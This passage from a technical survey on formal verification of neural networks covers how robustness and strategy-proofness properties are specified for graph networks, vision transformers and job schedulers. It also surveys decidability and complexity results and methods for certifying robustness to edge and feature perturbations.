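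Symmetry can also reduce the number of graphs to check. Suppose the 20 fragile edges join one central node to 20 neighbours that have identical features and no other edges. The 1,351 perturbed graphs then have only four distinct structures, one for each number of deletions from zero to three. Symmetry also makes some properties impossible to satisfy with any choice of weights. In the original graph, a message-passing network gives all 20 neighbours the same label, so a property that requires different labels for two of them is always false.

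The task determines which changes preserve an input's meaning. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann point out that ignoring rotation may suit outlining cell nuclei but not recognizing handwritten digits, where it would make 6 and 9 the same.

### Strategy-proof job scheduling

Some useful properties allow the prediction to change. Wu and colleagues checked one of these, strategy-proofness, on Decima, the graph network that schedules computing jobs. Each job is a graph of stages, where an edge means that one stage needs another's output. Decima scores all stages that are ready to run and picks the one with the highest score. It is strategy-proof if users can never get a job scheduled sooner by exaggerating its size.

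Suppose Decima currently picks a stage from someone else's job. For each ready stage of the dishonest user's job, let D be the estimated total duration and T the number of tasks. The user may report any D′ from D to α_D·D and any T′ from T to α_T·T, as long as the average task doesn't become shorter:

D′/T′ ≥ D/T

Since D and T are constants, this is the linear constraint D′T ≥ DT′. The input set is therefore a box with part cut away. The output condition is that no stage of this user's job receives the highest score.

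Decima may still change its choice, as long as it doesn't choose the dishonest user. Strategy-proofness is therefore weaker than robustness for the same inputs, so it is reasonable to require it over a much larger set. Wu and colleagues let users exaggerate both numbers by a factor of up to 20. They report 298 queries, with 257 proved, 20 disproved and 28 undecided, although these three figures add up to 305.

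The counterexamples show that Decima isn't always strategy-proof. They don't measure how often lying would benefit a user in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues chose moments when the two leading jobs had similar scores and assigned the lower-scoring one to the dishonest user.

A second version of the property covers a sequence of decisions. If a job remains unscheduled for T steps under honest reporting, where T now counts decisions, exaggeration must not get it scheduled within those steps. The verifier must follow every sequence of choices Decima could make, because each choice changes the graph for the next one.

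Both versions concern one concrete set of jobs with fixed edges. Covering all feature values on the same graph would require two copies of the network, one for the honest reports and one for the false ones. Wu and colleagues also describe how to cover every job set with fewer than N nodes by running a separate query for each of the finitely many graph structures, but they leave both extensions to future work.

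### Pixels, adversarial patches and tokens

Specifications for vision transformers mostly use the same pixel box as those for other image classifiers. The contest's vision transformer benchmark uses ε = 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. The intervals can have different widths. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, another contest benchmark includes specifications that allow changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 input values.

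Other norm balls limit the total change instead. A Euclidean ball contains the images for which the square root of the sum of squared changes is at most ε. To handle this, linear bound propagation only needs to replace ‖A‖₁ with the Euclidean length ‖A‖₂ in the formula for the minimum. The same ε allows a much larger total change in the box than in the Euclidean ball. For an image with 3,072 values, the corners of the box lie at a Euclidean distance of about 55ε from the centre.

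An adversarial patch allows large changes in a small region. If the attacker may repaint any 5 × 5 pixel square in a 32 × 32 image, the square has 28 × 28 = 784 possible positions. Each position gives a box in which 75 colour values are free and all others are fixed, and the property must hold on all 784 boxes. With image patches of 8 × 8 pixels, the repainted square overlaps at most four of the 16 tokens, but attention spreads its influence to the rest.

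It may seem simpler to skip the patch embedding and put a box directly on the tokens. This states a different property. Suppose an image patch has two pixels, p₁ and p₂, and its token has the entries

t₁ = p₁ + p₂ and t₂ = p₁ − p₂.

If each pixel can change by up to 0.1, each token entry can change by up to 0.2, but the absolute values of the two entries' changes can add up to at most 0.2. The reachable tokens therefore form a diamond with half the area of the surrounding box. The corner of the box where both entries rise by 0.2 is unreachable because p₁ would have to rise by 0.2, twice the permitted amount.

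A proof over the token box therefore also holds for the pixel box, but a counterexample may not correspond to any permitted image. A token box can also contain the tokens of images that the pixel box excludes. For example, if a token's only entry were p₁ + p₂, raising one pixel by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 would leave the token unchanged. Such changes exist whenever a token has fewer entries than its patch has pixel values. Researchers often perturb word vectors because text has no pixel values to vary, but for images the pixel box is available, and including the linear embedding loses no precision.

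### Inputs to an image generator

Two benchmarks in the contest place a trained image generator in front of the network and specify the generator's inputs instead of the pixels, because a range of values for each pixel can't describe a change of weather or the position of a car.

In the first, called cGAN, a generator produces a camera image of a vehicle ahead from five inputs, which are the intended distance to the vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the distance from the image and scores how real the image looks. In the property Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues describe, if the five inputs stay within small ranges, the estimated distance must stay within a slightly wider range around the intended one. The combined networks include versions with vision transformers and have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. Splitting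 the input ranges is practical again because there are only five inputs.

The guarantee covers every image that the generator produces from the specified inputs, including images that differ in almost every pixel, but not real scenes that the generator never produces. The specification also compares one trained network with another, not with the distance visible in the image, so a generator and a discriminator that shared the same error could still satisfy it.

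The second benchmark, LinearizeNN, uses a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. Its inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that control the appearance of the scene. The property is that the controller's output stays close to a simple linear model:

Mx + b + L ≤ f(x) ≤ Mx + b + U

M and b define the linear model, and L and U set the permitted error. An engineer can then analyse the aircraft's motion using the linear model and add the error as a margin. Unlike in a robustness property, the permitted output changes with the input.

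### What VNN-LIB and ONNX can express

Verifiers in the contest read two files, one with the network in ONNX format and one with the property in the VNN-LIB language. ONNX is a general format that stores a trained network as a sequence of operations on arrays. The VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample to the property, for instance an image inside the box for which another class scores at least as high as the correct one. If the verifier shows that no input meets this description, the property holds. VNN-LIB has "and" and "or", so a single query can cover all 784 boxes of the adversarial patch.

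*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes version 1.0 as a fragment of linear real arithmetic that can refer to only one network. Benchmark designers worked around these limits by moving parts of the property into the network. For LinearizeNN, they added a connection that copies the inputs to the output, because the format didn't let them relate the two directly. For a benchmark on electric power grids, they built the physical constraints into extra layers, because the format had no sines or cosines.

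Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object to such workarounds because the network that the verifier analyses is then no longer the one in use. If someone merges several copies of a network into one file, the verifier also can't reuse its bounds from one copy to the next. Their new version makes these changes:

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Networks in a query | One | Several, including copies of the same one |
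| Inputs and outputs | One array of each | Any number, each with a fixed shape |
| Values inside the network | Not available | Available by name |
| Number types | Unstated | Stated for every variable |
| Syntax and meaning | Informal | Formally defined |

A query can now express the LinearizeNN condition directly and run two copies of a network on different inputs, which the general form of strategy-proofness requires. Version 2.0 still doesn't support sines or cosines. Uptake was quick, and every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 contest had a version in the new format.

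A variable graph fits as long as the number of nodes stays fixed. The adjacency matrix becomes a second input next to the features, and the ONNX file computes the messages and degrees from it. For three nodes in a row with two classes, the main lines of a query could be:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float32 [3,1])
  (declare-input  A float32 [3,3])
  (declare-output Y float32 [3,2]))
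(assert (or (== A[0,1] 0.0) (== A[0,1] 1.0)))
(assert (or (== A[1,2] 0.0) (== A[1,2] 1.0)))
(assert (>= (+ A[0,1] A[1,2]) 1.0))
(assert (<= Y[1,0] Y[1,1]))
```

The first two assertions make each edge either present or absent. The third sets the budget by requiring at least one of the two edges to remain. The last describes the failure, in which the middle node no longer clearly belongs to class 0. A full query would also fix the features and the remaining matrix entries, and make the matrix symmetric.

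Many graph libraries store a graph as a list of edges instead of a matrix. Deleting an edge shortens the list, but VNN-LIB requires fixed shapes, so the user would first have to convert the network. VNN-LIB also can't express properties over graphs of every size, because each query declares arrays of particular sizes.

A verifier may also be unable to answer a query that can be written, because the edges now multiply the features inside the network. None of the benchmarks that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues list for 2026 contains a graph network. The "cora" benchmark consists of image classifiers and is unrelated to the Cora citation graph. Researchers in graph verification mostly compare their tools on their own test sets.

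### Small perturbation sets and realistic changes

Small budgets and pixel boxes leave out many changes that occur in practice. Nobody notices when a photograph shifts sideways by one pixel, but the shift can change values along a sharp border between black and white by the full range, 255 times as much as the contest's box permits. A fraudster may open dozens of accounts instead of deleting three payments. As Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann argue, a change can be large by the usual measures and still preserve the meaning of the input. A small change can also alter the meaning. Removing a single bond can turn a molecule into a different substance, so an unchanged prediction may be wrong.

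This is a good argument against relying on one standard perturbation set, but a weaker one against verification, because the user can choose the set. For graphs, the user can mark as fragile only the edges an attacker is able to alter. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann also let the user assign different costs to insertions and deletions, so that the budget reflects which changes are difficult. For images, any transformation with a known formula can be added as extra layers in front of the network, as a generator can. The specification then bounds an angle or a brightness instead of thousands of pixels.

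The small sets remain useful as a minimum requirement. A network whose prediction changes when each pixel moves by 1/255 has a defect, however well it performs in rain or fog, but passing that test is little evidence about its performance in those conditions. The richer specifications are harder to prove because wider input sets and additional layers loosen the bounds. No verifier can check whether a generator or a list of fragile edges matches what happens in the world, so that part of the argument has to rest on observation.

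## When is verification possible in principle, and what does it cost?

If an edge budget limits the changes to a given graph, a verifier can unroll the network for each of the finitely many permitted graphs and run a complete method on it. This procedure always stops with the right answer, so the problem is decidable. It may still take impractically long, and finding a successful attack within an edge budget is NP-complete.

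A global property covers infinitely many graphs. A verifier could check them from the smallest upwards and would eventually find a counterexample if one exists. If none exists, the search never ends, and a proof needs an argument that covers all the remaining graphs at once. Whether an algorithm can always produce such an argument depends on details of the network that may look minor, such as its activation function or numerical precision.

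### Graph classifiers on graphs of every size

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, studied output reachability, the question of whether any permitted graph leads to a given output. If that output represents a failure, verifying the network means showing that no permitted graph leads to it. They proved that every algorithm for this question fails on some graph classifier, either by answering wrongly or by never stopping. The corresponding question for ordinary ReLU networks is decidable.

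The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle that no algorithm can solve in general. The puzzle supplies a few kinds of tile, each with one word on the top and another on the bottom. The task is to lay tiles in a row, with repeats allowed, so that the top and the bottom spell the same word. Sälzer and Lange give this example:

| | Tile 1 | Tile 2 | Tile 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | aab | b | ba |
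| Bottom | aa | abb | bb |

The row 1, 3, 1, 2 spells aabbaaabb on both sides. Another set of tiles may have only much longer solutions, and no algorithm can compute in advance how long a row to try before giving up.

A graph can represent a solution. One chain of nodes holds the letters of the top word, a second holds those of the bottom word, and edges join matching positions. A third chain has one node per tile, linked to the nodes where the tile's two words begin. Each node's features record its letter, tile and position number.

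The network then checks linear conditions on each node's features and the sum of its neighbours' features. For example, twice the position number of a node inside a chain must equal the sum of its two neighbours' position numbers. Since the first node holds 1 and the second holds 2, the rest must hold 3, 4, 5 and so on. A detached ring of nodes that all hold the same number would also pass this check. To exclude such rings, the network compares the number of nodes in the chain with the last position number, which requires a sum over the whole graph.

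ReLU units turn each condition into a penalty. For the condition x ≤ m, the penalty is

max( max(x − m, 0) − max(x − m − 1, 0), 0 ),

which is 0 if the condition holds and positive otherwise. Penalties are never negative, so they can't cancel when the pooling step adds them up. The network outputs 0 exactly when the graph spells out a solution, and it needs only one message-passing layer to do so. An algorithm that could always decide whether some graph produces the output 0 would therefore solve the puzzle.

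If a graph classifier violates the desired property, a search that runs long enough will find a counterexample. The theorem therefore limits proofs: for any sound verifier, some graph classifier has the property but the verifier never proves it. Otherwise, running the verifier and the search in parallel would decide every case, which the theorem rules out.

The undecidability proof needs graphs with any number of nodes, features that can hold arbitrarily large whole numbers, and nodes with up to four neighbours. It also uses sums for both aggregation and pooling. The problem is decidable if the number of nodes has a fixed limit, so the theorem doesn't affect robustness within an edge budget.

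### Node classifiers on graphs of bounded degree

Sälzer and Lange also showed that verification of node classifiers is decidable if no node may have more than d neighbours. They unfold the classified node's K-step neighbourhood into a tree, where K is the number of layers. This node is the root, its neighbours are its children, and their other neighbours form the next level. A node that lies on a cycle appears several times. The network's output at the root is the same as in the original graph. Because each node has at most d neighbours, there are finitely many tree shapes of depth K, so the verifier can unroll the network on each one and check the result as a ReLU network.

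With at most four neighbours per node, there are 70 shapes for two layers, 82,251 for three and about 2 × 10¹⁴ for four. Without the limit on neighbours, a specification could require one node to be connected to all others. That node could then do the summing that the pooling step did before, making the problem undecidable again.

Complexity classes describe more precisely how much computation verification requires. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it runs. NEXPTIME is the exponential counterpart of NP, in which a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to complete verifiers. The results below mostly concern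 satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the network accepts some node of some graph. In verification, an accepted node is a counterexample.

*Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard* (Sälzer, 2026) settles the complexity of satisfiability for graphs of bounded degree whose features may be any rational numbers. The problem is NEXPTIME-complete, even when each node has at most three neighbours. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proposed the idea of the proof. The digits of a single rational number can store the entire memory of a simple computer, and linear operations can shift them. The root of a tree stores the first and last states of a long computation, its two children store the endpoints of the two halves, and so on down to single steps at the leaves. Twenty levels are enough for a computation of over a million steps, and the network only has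 to check that neighbouring endpoints match.

If the features come from a fixed finite set, the complexity drops to PSPACE, even though the permitted graph shapes are the same. The extra complexity comes from the unlimited precision of the features.

### Networks as formulas that count neighbours

Under other conditions, verification is possible without limiting the number of neighbours. *A Logic for Reasoning about Aggregate-Combine Graph Neural Networks* (Nunn, Sälzer and colleagues, 2024) translates a network into a logical formula and tests whether the formula is satisfiable. The method requires features that are 0 or 1, integer weights, sum aggregation and the truncated ReLU, σ(x) = min(1, max(0, x)). Since σ turns every whole number into 0 or 1, each value that a layer outputs is a truth value, and a formula can describe when it is 1.

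The logic K# extends "and", "or" and "not" with linear inequalities over two kinds of term. The term #φ is the number of neighbours at which the formula φ holds, and 1_φ is 1 if φ holds at the node itself and 0 otherwise.

Consider a small fraud detector for a payment network. Let p_v = 1 if a customer has reported account v, and q_v = 1 if the bank has checked its owner. The network has two layers, and the sums run over all accounts u that have paid v:

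y_v = σ( Σ p_u − Σ q_u )  
z_v = σ( y_v + Σ y_u − 1 )

It labels v fraudulent if z_v = 1. For a whole number x, σ(x) is 1 exactly when x ≥ 1, so the two layers become

φ₁ = ( #p − #q ≥ 1 )  
φ₂ = ( 1_φ₁ + #φ₁ ≥ 2 )

The first formula holds for accounts with more reported payers than checked ones. The second holds for exactly the accounts that the network labels fraudulent.

Suppose an account with no incoming payments must never receive this label. A violation would satisfy φ₂ ∧ (#⊤ = 0), where #⊤ counts all neighbours because ⊤ is true everywhere. Without neighbours, every count is 0 and φ₁ is false, so φ₂ would require 0 ≥ 2. No graph satisfies the formula, so the property holds for payment networks of every size.

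The property fails if it also covers accounts with one incoming payment. Let w pay u and u pay v, and suppose customers have reported u and w but the bank has checked nobody. Then y_u = y_v = 1 and z_v = σ(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, so the network labels v fraudulent.

First-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists", can't express even φ₁. Nunn and colleagues show that it can't express that a node has more neighbours of one kind than of another. The translation takes polynomial time because the formulas for later layers refer back to earlier ones instead of copying them. Satisfiability in K# is PSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether a network accepts exactly the nodes that a given formula describes.

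*Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (Benedikt, Lu and Tan, 2024) also allows rational weights. Each layer can still produce only finitely many values. If a layer multiplies a count of neighbours by 1/10 and applies σ, the result is one of the eleven values 0, 0.1, …, 1, however large the graph is. The translation therefore uses one formula for each possible value. This argument can fail with an irrational weight, because √2·a − b takes infinitely many values between 0 and 1 as a and b range over the whole numbers.

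With rational weights and the truncated ReLU, satisfiability remains PSPACE-complete, and for a fixed number of layers it is NP-complete. The algorithm again uses trees, because a network that accepts any node also accepts the root of some tree with depth no greater than the number of layers the network has. Such a tree may have exponentially many nodes, but the algorithm can guess and check it one branch at a time without storing the rest.

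### Global readout and unbounded activations

Some graph networks have a global readout, in which each layer also adds up the features of all nodes in the graph. Benedikt and colleagues proved that this readout makes satisfiability undecidable if messages travel both ways along directed edges, even with the truncated ReLU. Their proof relies on the answer to Hilbert's tenth problem, which is that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations has a solution in whole numbers.

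Their construction represents each unknown in the equations by a group of nodes whose size is the unknown's value. To enforce a = b·c, every node in group B must send edges to exactly c nodes in group A, and every node in group A must receive exactly one edge from group B. If b = 2 and c = 3, two nodes send three edges each, so group A must have six nodes. The readout is necessary because each node in group B has to compare its number of edges with the size of group C, whose nodes may be anywhere in the graph.

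The following table gives the results for networks with exact arithmetic, sum aggregation and features that are 0 or 1.

| Activation | Global readout | Direction of messages | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated ReLU | No | One way or both | PSPACE-complete |
| Truncated ReLU | Yes | One way | NEXPTIME-complete for integer values |
| Truncated ReLU | Yes | Both ways | Undecidable |
| ReLU | No | One way | NEXPTIME-complete |
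| ReLU | No | Both ways | Undecidable |
| ReLU | Yes | One way or both | Undecidable |

The second row comes from *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025), and the others come from Benedikt and colleagues. Verification is harder with the ordinary ReLU because its output has no upper limit, so a feature can grow with the graph and the set of possible values is no longer finite.

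Some restrictions restore decidability. According to Sälzer, verification is decidable for networks with the truncated ReLU that use both neighbour sums and global sums, provided the two occur in separate layers. For some ReLU networks, verification is decidable if the output never falls when features or edges are added, because such networks can be translated into Datalog, a simple rule language.

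### Finite-precision arithmetic

The results so far assume exact numbers, but real networks are quantized, storing each number in a fixed number of bits. In *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025) show that verification is PSPACE-complete for quantized networks on directed graphs, with sum aggregation and no readout. This holds for almost any activation function, including ReLU, and with or without a limit on the number of neighbours. A 32-bit number can take at most 2³² values, so the set of possible features is finite whatever the activation function. The problem is PSPACE-hard even with three-bit numbers.

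The method tries to build a counterexample by guessing values and adding neighbours as needed. In one example, a network computes a bot score of ReLU(x/125) for an account that sends x messages per minute. The property is that every account with x ≥ 100 scores at least 0.9. The method tries x = 100, which gives a score of 0.8 and violates the property. A second output of the network depends on the neighbours' messages, so the method adds four neighbours that send 250 each to complete the graph. If the required score is 0.6 instead, the property holds, because the lowest possible score for these accounts is 0.8.

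Quantized networks with a global readout are harder to verify. Chernobrovkin and colleagues proved that satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete for these networks and that verifying a property is coNEXPTIME-complete. This is still an improvement on exact arithmetic, where the problem can be undecidable. The readout adds little computation when the network runs on one graph, but a verifier has to reason about the sum over all nodes for every possible graph.

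NEXPTIME is provably different from NP, so these problems can't all have short counterexamples that are quick to check. If the user limits the number of nodes, satisfiability becomes NP-complete. The finite-precision assumption reduces accuracy only slightly. On a protein-interaction dataset, Chernobrovkin and colleagues found that 16-bit and 8-bit versions of their networks performed almost as well as the full-precision ones.

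### Transformers and the number of tokens

A text transformer can take a sequence of any length, which raises the same problem as a graph of any size. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) asked in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* whether a given transformer encoder, a stack of attention and feedforward layers, accepts at least one input. This question is undecidable for the idealised encoders that theorists usually study.

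Fixed-width arithmetic makes the problem decidable, a result attributed to the limited attention of such encoders. For example, if n tokens have equal scores, softmax gives each a weight of 1/n, which arithmetic with four decimal places rounds to zero once n exceeds 20,000. The problem remains computationally demanding, as it is NEXPTIME-hard in some settings and solvable in NEXPTIME in others. The result for quantized graph networks with a global readout is similar, and attention, like a global readout, draws on the whole input.

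A vision transformer for images of a fixed size always has the same number of tokens, so the undecidability result, which needs inputs that can grow to hold ever longer computations, doesn't apply to it. For an 8-bit, 32 by 32 colour image, a perturbation of 1/255 allows at most three values for each of the 3,072 numbers. That makes about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ images, which is finite but far too many to list.

If pixels can take any real value, a verifier can apply branch and bound to the pixel box. If the network is continuous and the bounds become exact as the boxes shrink, the search stops unless the lowest margin is exactly zero, in which case it may run forever.

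Fixing the number of tokens also lowers the theoretical complexity. In finite precision, a counterexample is a single image, and running the network once is enough to check it, so the search for one is in NP. The search can still be hard, because the feedforward parts of a transformer are often ReLU networks, and verifying a ReLU network is NP-hard even without attention.

### Worst cases and practical tools

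The undecidability theorems rule out a verifier that always gives the right answer for every graph classifier on graphs of every size. Most existing tools solve a much smaller problem, such as checking one graph under a limited number of changes, or one image whose pixels each vary within a fixed range. A verifier for graphs of every size could still prove many useful properties if it were allowed to return "unknown" for some networks.

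The hardness proofs also rely on networks designed to encode a puzzle or a long computation. There is no particular reason to expect training to produce such networks, so typical cases may be much easier to verify. Nunn and colleagues point out that checking a system against a specification in linear temporal logic, a common task in hardware and software verification, is in PSPACE too. They suggest that good heuristics could make graph network verification practical as well.

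So far there is little evidence that these algorithms work in practice. A PSPACE algorithm may have to choose among billions of values at each step. A reader can verify the one-layer bot detector of Sälzer and colleagues with a single division, but they note that a full proof using their general method is too long to write out by hand. They built a prototype in Python. Chernobrovkin and colleagues built one for graphs with a limited number of nodes, and describe its results as further evidence of how hard the problem is.

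The theorems are more useful for designing networks. Graph networks often have only two or three layers, and with a fixed number of layers, the PSPACE-complete problem for the truncated ReLU becomes NP-complete. A designer who needs guarantees for graphs of every size can use the truncated ReLU and leave out the readout. That works for labelling accounts in a payment network, but a model that classifies whole molecules needs some way to combine the features of all their atoms.

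## How are approximate guarantees computed for graph networks?

Checking every permitted graph separately gives the right answer but soon becomes infeasible. In a citation network with 8,416 edges, an attacker who may delete three of them can produce about 10¹¹ graphs. Approximate methods instead compute a single lower bound on the margin that holds for all of these graphs.

The first methods, from 2019, let either the features or the edges vary, but not both, because each message in the first layer then multiplies at most one unknown by a constant. Later methods had to handle products of unknowns.

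### Binary features and a dual bound

In many citation datasets, each node is a paper, and each feature is 1 if a certain word occurs in the paper and 0 otherwise. A small interval around such a feature is no use because the feature can only flip between 0 and 1. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, therefore assumed an attacker who can flip at most q features at any one node and Q in total. They kept the edges fixed and used the standard graph convolutional network. The attacker can also flip features of neighbouring papers, since these affect the prediction.

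They relaxed the problem in two ways. First, the output of each unstable ReLU may take any value from the larger of 0 and its input up to its upper line. Second, each feature may take any value from 0 to 1, as long as the changes add up to at most q per node and Q overall. This gives a linear program whose minimum is a lower bound on the margin. The second relaxation does not loosen the bound, because the program always has an optimal solution in which every feature is 0 or 1, so all the error comes from relaxing the ReLUs.

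Solving a large linear program for every node would still be slow. However, every linear program has a dual, a second problem in which any feasible solution gives a valid lower bound for the first. The verifier can therefore pick a reasonable dual solution without optimising it. It then computes the bound in one backward pass through the network, much like the backward substitution in CROWN. For each feature, the same pass also computes Δ, the amount by which flipping the feature lowers the bound.

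Suppose the bound is 1.75 before any flips, with a local budget of q = 2 flips per node and a global budget of Q = 3. The Δ values are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 for the three features of node u, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for those of node w. The worst allowed attack flips the two features of u with the largest Δ and the one of w with the largest Δ, which lowers the bound by 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.7. The bound is then 0.05, which proves robustness because it is positive. Without the local budget, the attacker could flip all three features of u, and the bound would be 1.75 − 1.8 = −0.05.

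The dual arrives at the same number by charging for flips. Let ρ be a price for every flip and η_n an extra price for flips at node n. For any prices that aren't negative, the damage is at most

Qρ + q Σ_n η_n + Σ max(Δ − η_n − ρ, 0),

where the last sum runs over all features of all nodes. With ρ = 0.3, η_u = 0.2 and η_w = 0, this is 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.7. Zügner and Günnemann derived a formula for the best prices, so the verifier only has to sort the values of Δ.

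The ReLU relaxation also needs limits on each unit's input. For the first hidden layer, the upper limit is the original value plus the Q largest increases that flips can cause, with at most q from each neighbour. No tighter limits exist for this layer. Deeper layers use plain interval bounds, which would loosen quickly, but the tested networks had only one hidden layer.

If the bound is negative, the verifier flips the features that the bound identified as most damaging and runs the real network on the perturbed input. If the margin is still negative, that input is a counterexample. With ordinary training and Q = 12, Zügner and Günnemann found counterexamples for about a quarter of the nodes in the citation network Cora-ML and two thirds of those in Citeseer. At most 30 per cent of nodes remained undecided for any dataset or value of Q. The low certification rate on Citeseer was therefore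 mostly due to the network's lack of robustness rather than the verifier's imprecision.

Since the bound is differentiable, it can also serve as a training objective. The following results are for Q = 12, with accuracy measured on nodes whose labels were not used to fit the predictions:

| Dataset | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, robust training | Accuracy, ordinary and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
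| Citeseer | 17% | 76% | 67%, 68% |
| Cora-ML | 54% | 91% | 83%, 83% |
| PubMed | 15% | 63% | 86%, 86% |

*Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) introduced a polyhedra-based method that produced tighter bounds in less time, again only for changes to features.

### Unrolling a job scheduler

Verifying a graph network on a fixed graph can also involve a very deep network. For example, Wu and colleagues unrolled the job scheduler Decima into more than 100 layers. Their tool, vegas, starts with an ordinary forward pass of linear bounds. If these are too loose, it works backwards from the assumption that the property fails, narrowing each neuron's range to the values that a failure would need. It then runs another forward pass with the narrower ranges and repeats the process until it finds a proof or stops making progress.

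The two-unit network from the first section shows why this helps. Its margin is m = 2.5 − a − b, where a = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and b = max(x₁ − x₂, 0), and linear bound propagation gave only m ≥ −0.5. A failure would require a + b ≥ 2.5. Neither unit can exceed 2, so both would have to be at least 0.5, and both ReLUs would be active. But then m = 2.5 − 2x₁, which is at least 0.5. This contradiction proves the property without splitting, whereas branch and bound needed two splits.

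In general, the backward pass solves two linear programs per neuron, one for each end of its range. The programs for neurons in the same layer don't depend on each other's results, so they can run in parallel. If the passes are inconclusive, vegas sends the tightened problem to a solver that splits it into cases.

Scheduling properties often compare one stage of a job with many others. Decima applies the same scoring network to every stage's vector, so vegas can check several stages together. Suppose three stages have one-number vectors in the ranges [−2, 2], [−1, 3] and [3, 5]. The tool first tries to prove the property for every value in [−2, 5]. If that fails, it checks the third stage separately and tries [−2, 3] for the other two. In the worst case, it checks every stage separately.

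For properties that span several decisions, vegas also reuses parts of the encoding. Scheduling a stage changes only its own job's graph, so vegas does not need to encode the other jobs' message-passing computations again. Wu and colleagues report that vegas was significantly more precise and scalable than baselines built on existing verifiers.

### Edge changes as a random walk

*Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) handles uncertain edges by using a network in which the edges affect only one step. An ordinary neural network first computes class scores for each node from that node's features alone. The final scores of a node v are then a weighted average of the scores of all nodes, where the edges determine the weights.

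The weights come from personalised PageRank, which uses a random walk starting at node v. At each step, the walk follows a random outgoing edge with probability α and otherwise jumps back to v. The weight of node u is the share of time the walk spends at u. No ReLU follows the averaging, so the margin is a linear function of these weights.

For two classes, let r_u be the difference between their scores at node u. Each node then has a value

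x_v = r_v + α · (mean of x_u over the nodes that v points to),

and the margin at v is (1 − α)x_v. An attacker who wants to lower the margin should delete edges to neighbours with above-average values and add edges to those with below-average values.

For example, let α = 0.5 and let node t point to u and w, each of which has a single fixed edge back to t. If r is 1 at t, 2 at u and −3 at w, then x_t = 1, x_u = 2.5 and x_w = −2.5, and the margin at t is 0.5. Deleting the edge to u lowers the margin because x_u is above the mean value of t's neighbours, which is 0. Solving the equations again without that edge gives x_t = −2/3 and a margin of −1/3, so the prediction changes.

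Choosing edges to minimize a walker's average reward is a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choices with random outcomes. Policy iteration solves it by alternating the two steps in the example. It computes all the values, then makes the most damaging changes that each node's local budget allows, and stops when the chosen edges no longer change. This finds the true minimum, so the certificate is exact when there are only local budgets. The most damaging changes don't depend on which node the attacker targets, so a dataset with seven classes needs at most 49 runs, one per pair of classes, to check every node.

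A global budget makes the problem NP-hard, because changes at different nodes count toward the same limit. Bojchevski and Günnemann relax the count of changed edges to a single linear constraint, where a changed edge at node v counts as the walker's visits to v divided by an upper bound on those visits. If the upper bound is twice the true number, each change counts as half, and the attacker in the relaxed problem can make twice as many. The certificate remains sound, but a negative bound no longer proves that an attack exists.

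Policy iteration took only a few rounds and a few seconds in total, even with 10,000 fragile edges. Many more nodes were robust when attackers could only delete edges than when they could also add them. Lowering α, which gives distant nodes less influence, made the network much more robust and reduced accuracy by at most 0.5 per cent. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann later generalised the method to attack budgets that weight additions and deletions differently.

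The speed depends on the architecture, and the method does not apply to a network with a ReLU between message-passing steps. Even the PageRank model is a slight variant of an existing one, because Bojchevski and Günnemann replaced its symmetric degree normalisation with a plain average over neighbours.

### Edge changes in graph convolutional networks

*Certifiable Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks under Structure Perturbations* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) keeps the usual network, including the symmetric normalisation and the ReLUs. The method covers only edge deletions. It assumes that an attacker may already have inserted some edges into the observed graph. If no permitted set of deletions changes the prediction, then any inserted edges made no difference to it.

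One method optimises directly over the entries of the normalised adjacency matrix instead of treating each edge as an unknown. Suppose two connected nodes have four neighbours each, and each node may lose one edge. Counting self-loops, the weight between them is 1/√(5 · 5) = 0.2. Deletions can change it to 0, 0.224 or 0.25. The relaxation allows any weight from 0 to 0.25 and adds constraints on each row and on the whole matrix, so that the weights can't all take their extreme values at once.

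After a linear relaxation of the ReLUs, uncertain weights still multiply uncertain hidden features. The problem is therefore a bilinear program, in which the objective multiplies pairs of variables and the constraints are linear. A branch-and-bound search solves a linear program at each step and can stop once its lower bound is positive. It also stops if the upper bound becomes negative, but then the result is "unknown", because the relaxed matrix may not correspond to any real graph.

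On Cora-ML, about 80 per cent of searches finished within 50 steps. Zügner and Günnemann certified up to twice as many nodes as with a standard linear relaxation, which bounds each product separately. They found that a single edge change could alter the predictions of up to 11 per cent of nodes. Training on adversarial graphs didn't seem to help. Only their earlier training method for feature changes consistently helped, although it didn't account for edge changes.

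*Certified Robustness of Graph Convolution Networks for Graph Classification under Topological Attacks* (Jin, Shi and colleagues, 2020) developed a certificate for graph classification with both local and global edge budgets. It combines Lagrange dualisation, which replaces a hard limit with a penalty, as ρ did above, with a convex envelope, the highest convex function that never exceeds the original. The paper computes the resulting bounds by dynamic programming, which solves each small subproblem once and reuses the answer. The certificate also relies on the simpler degree normalisation.

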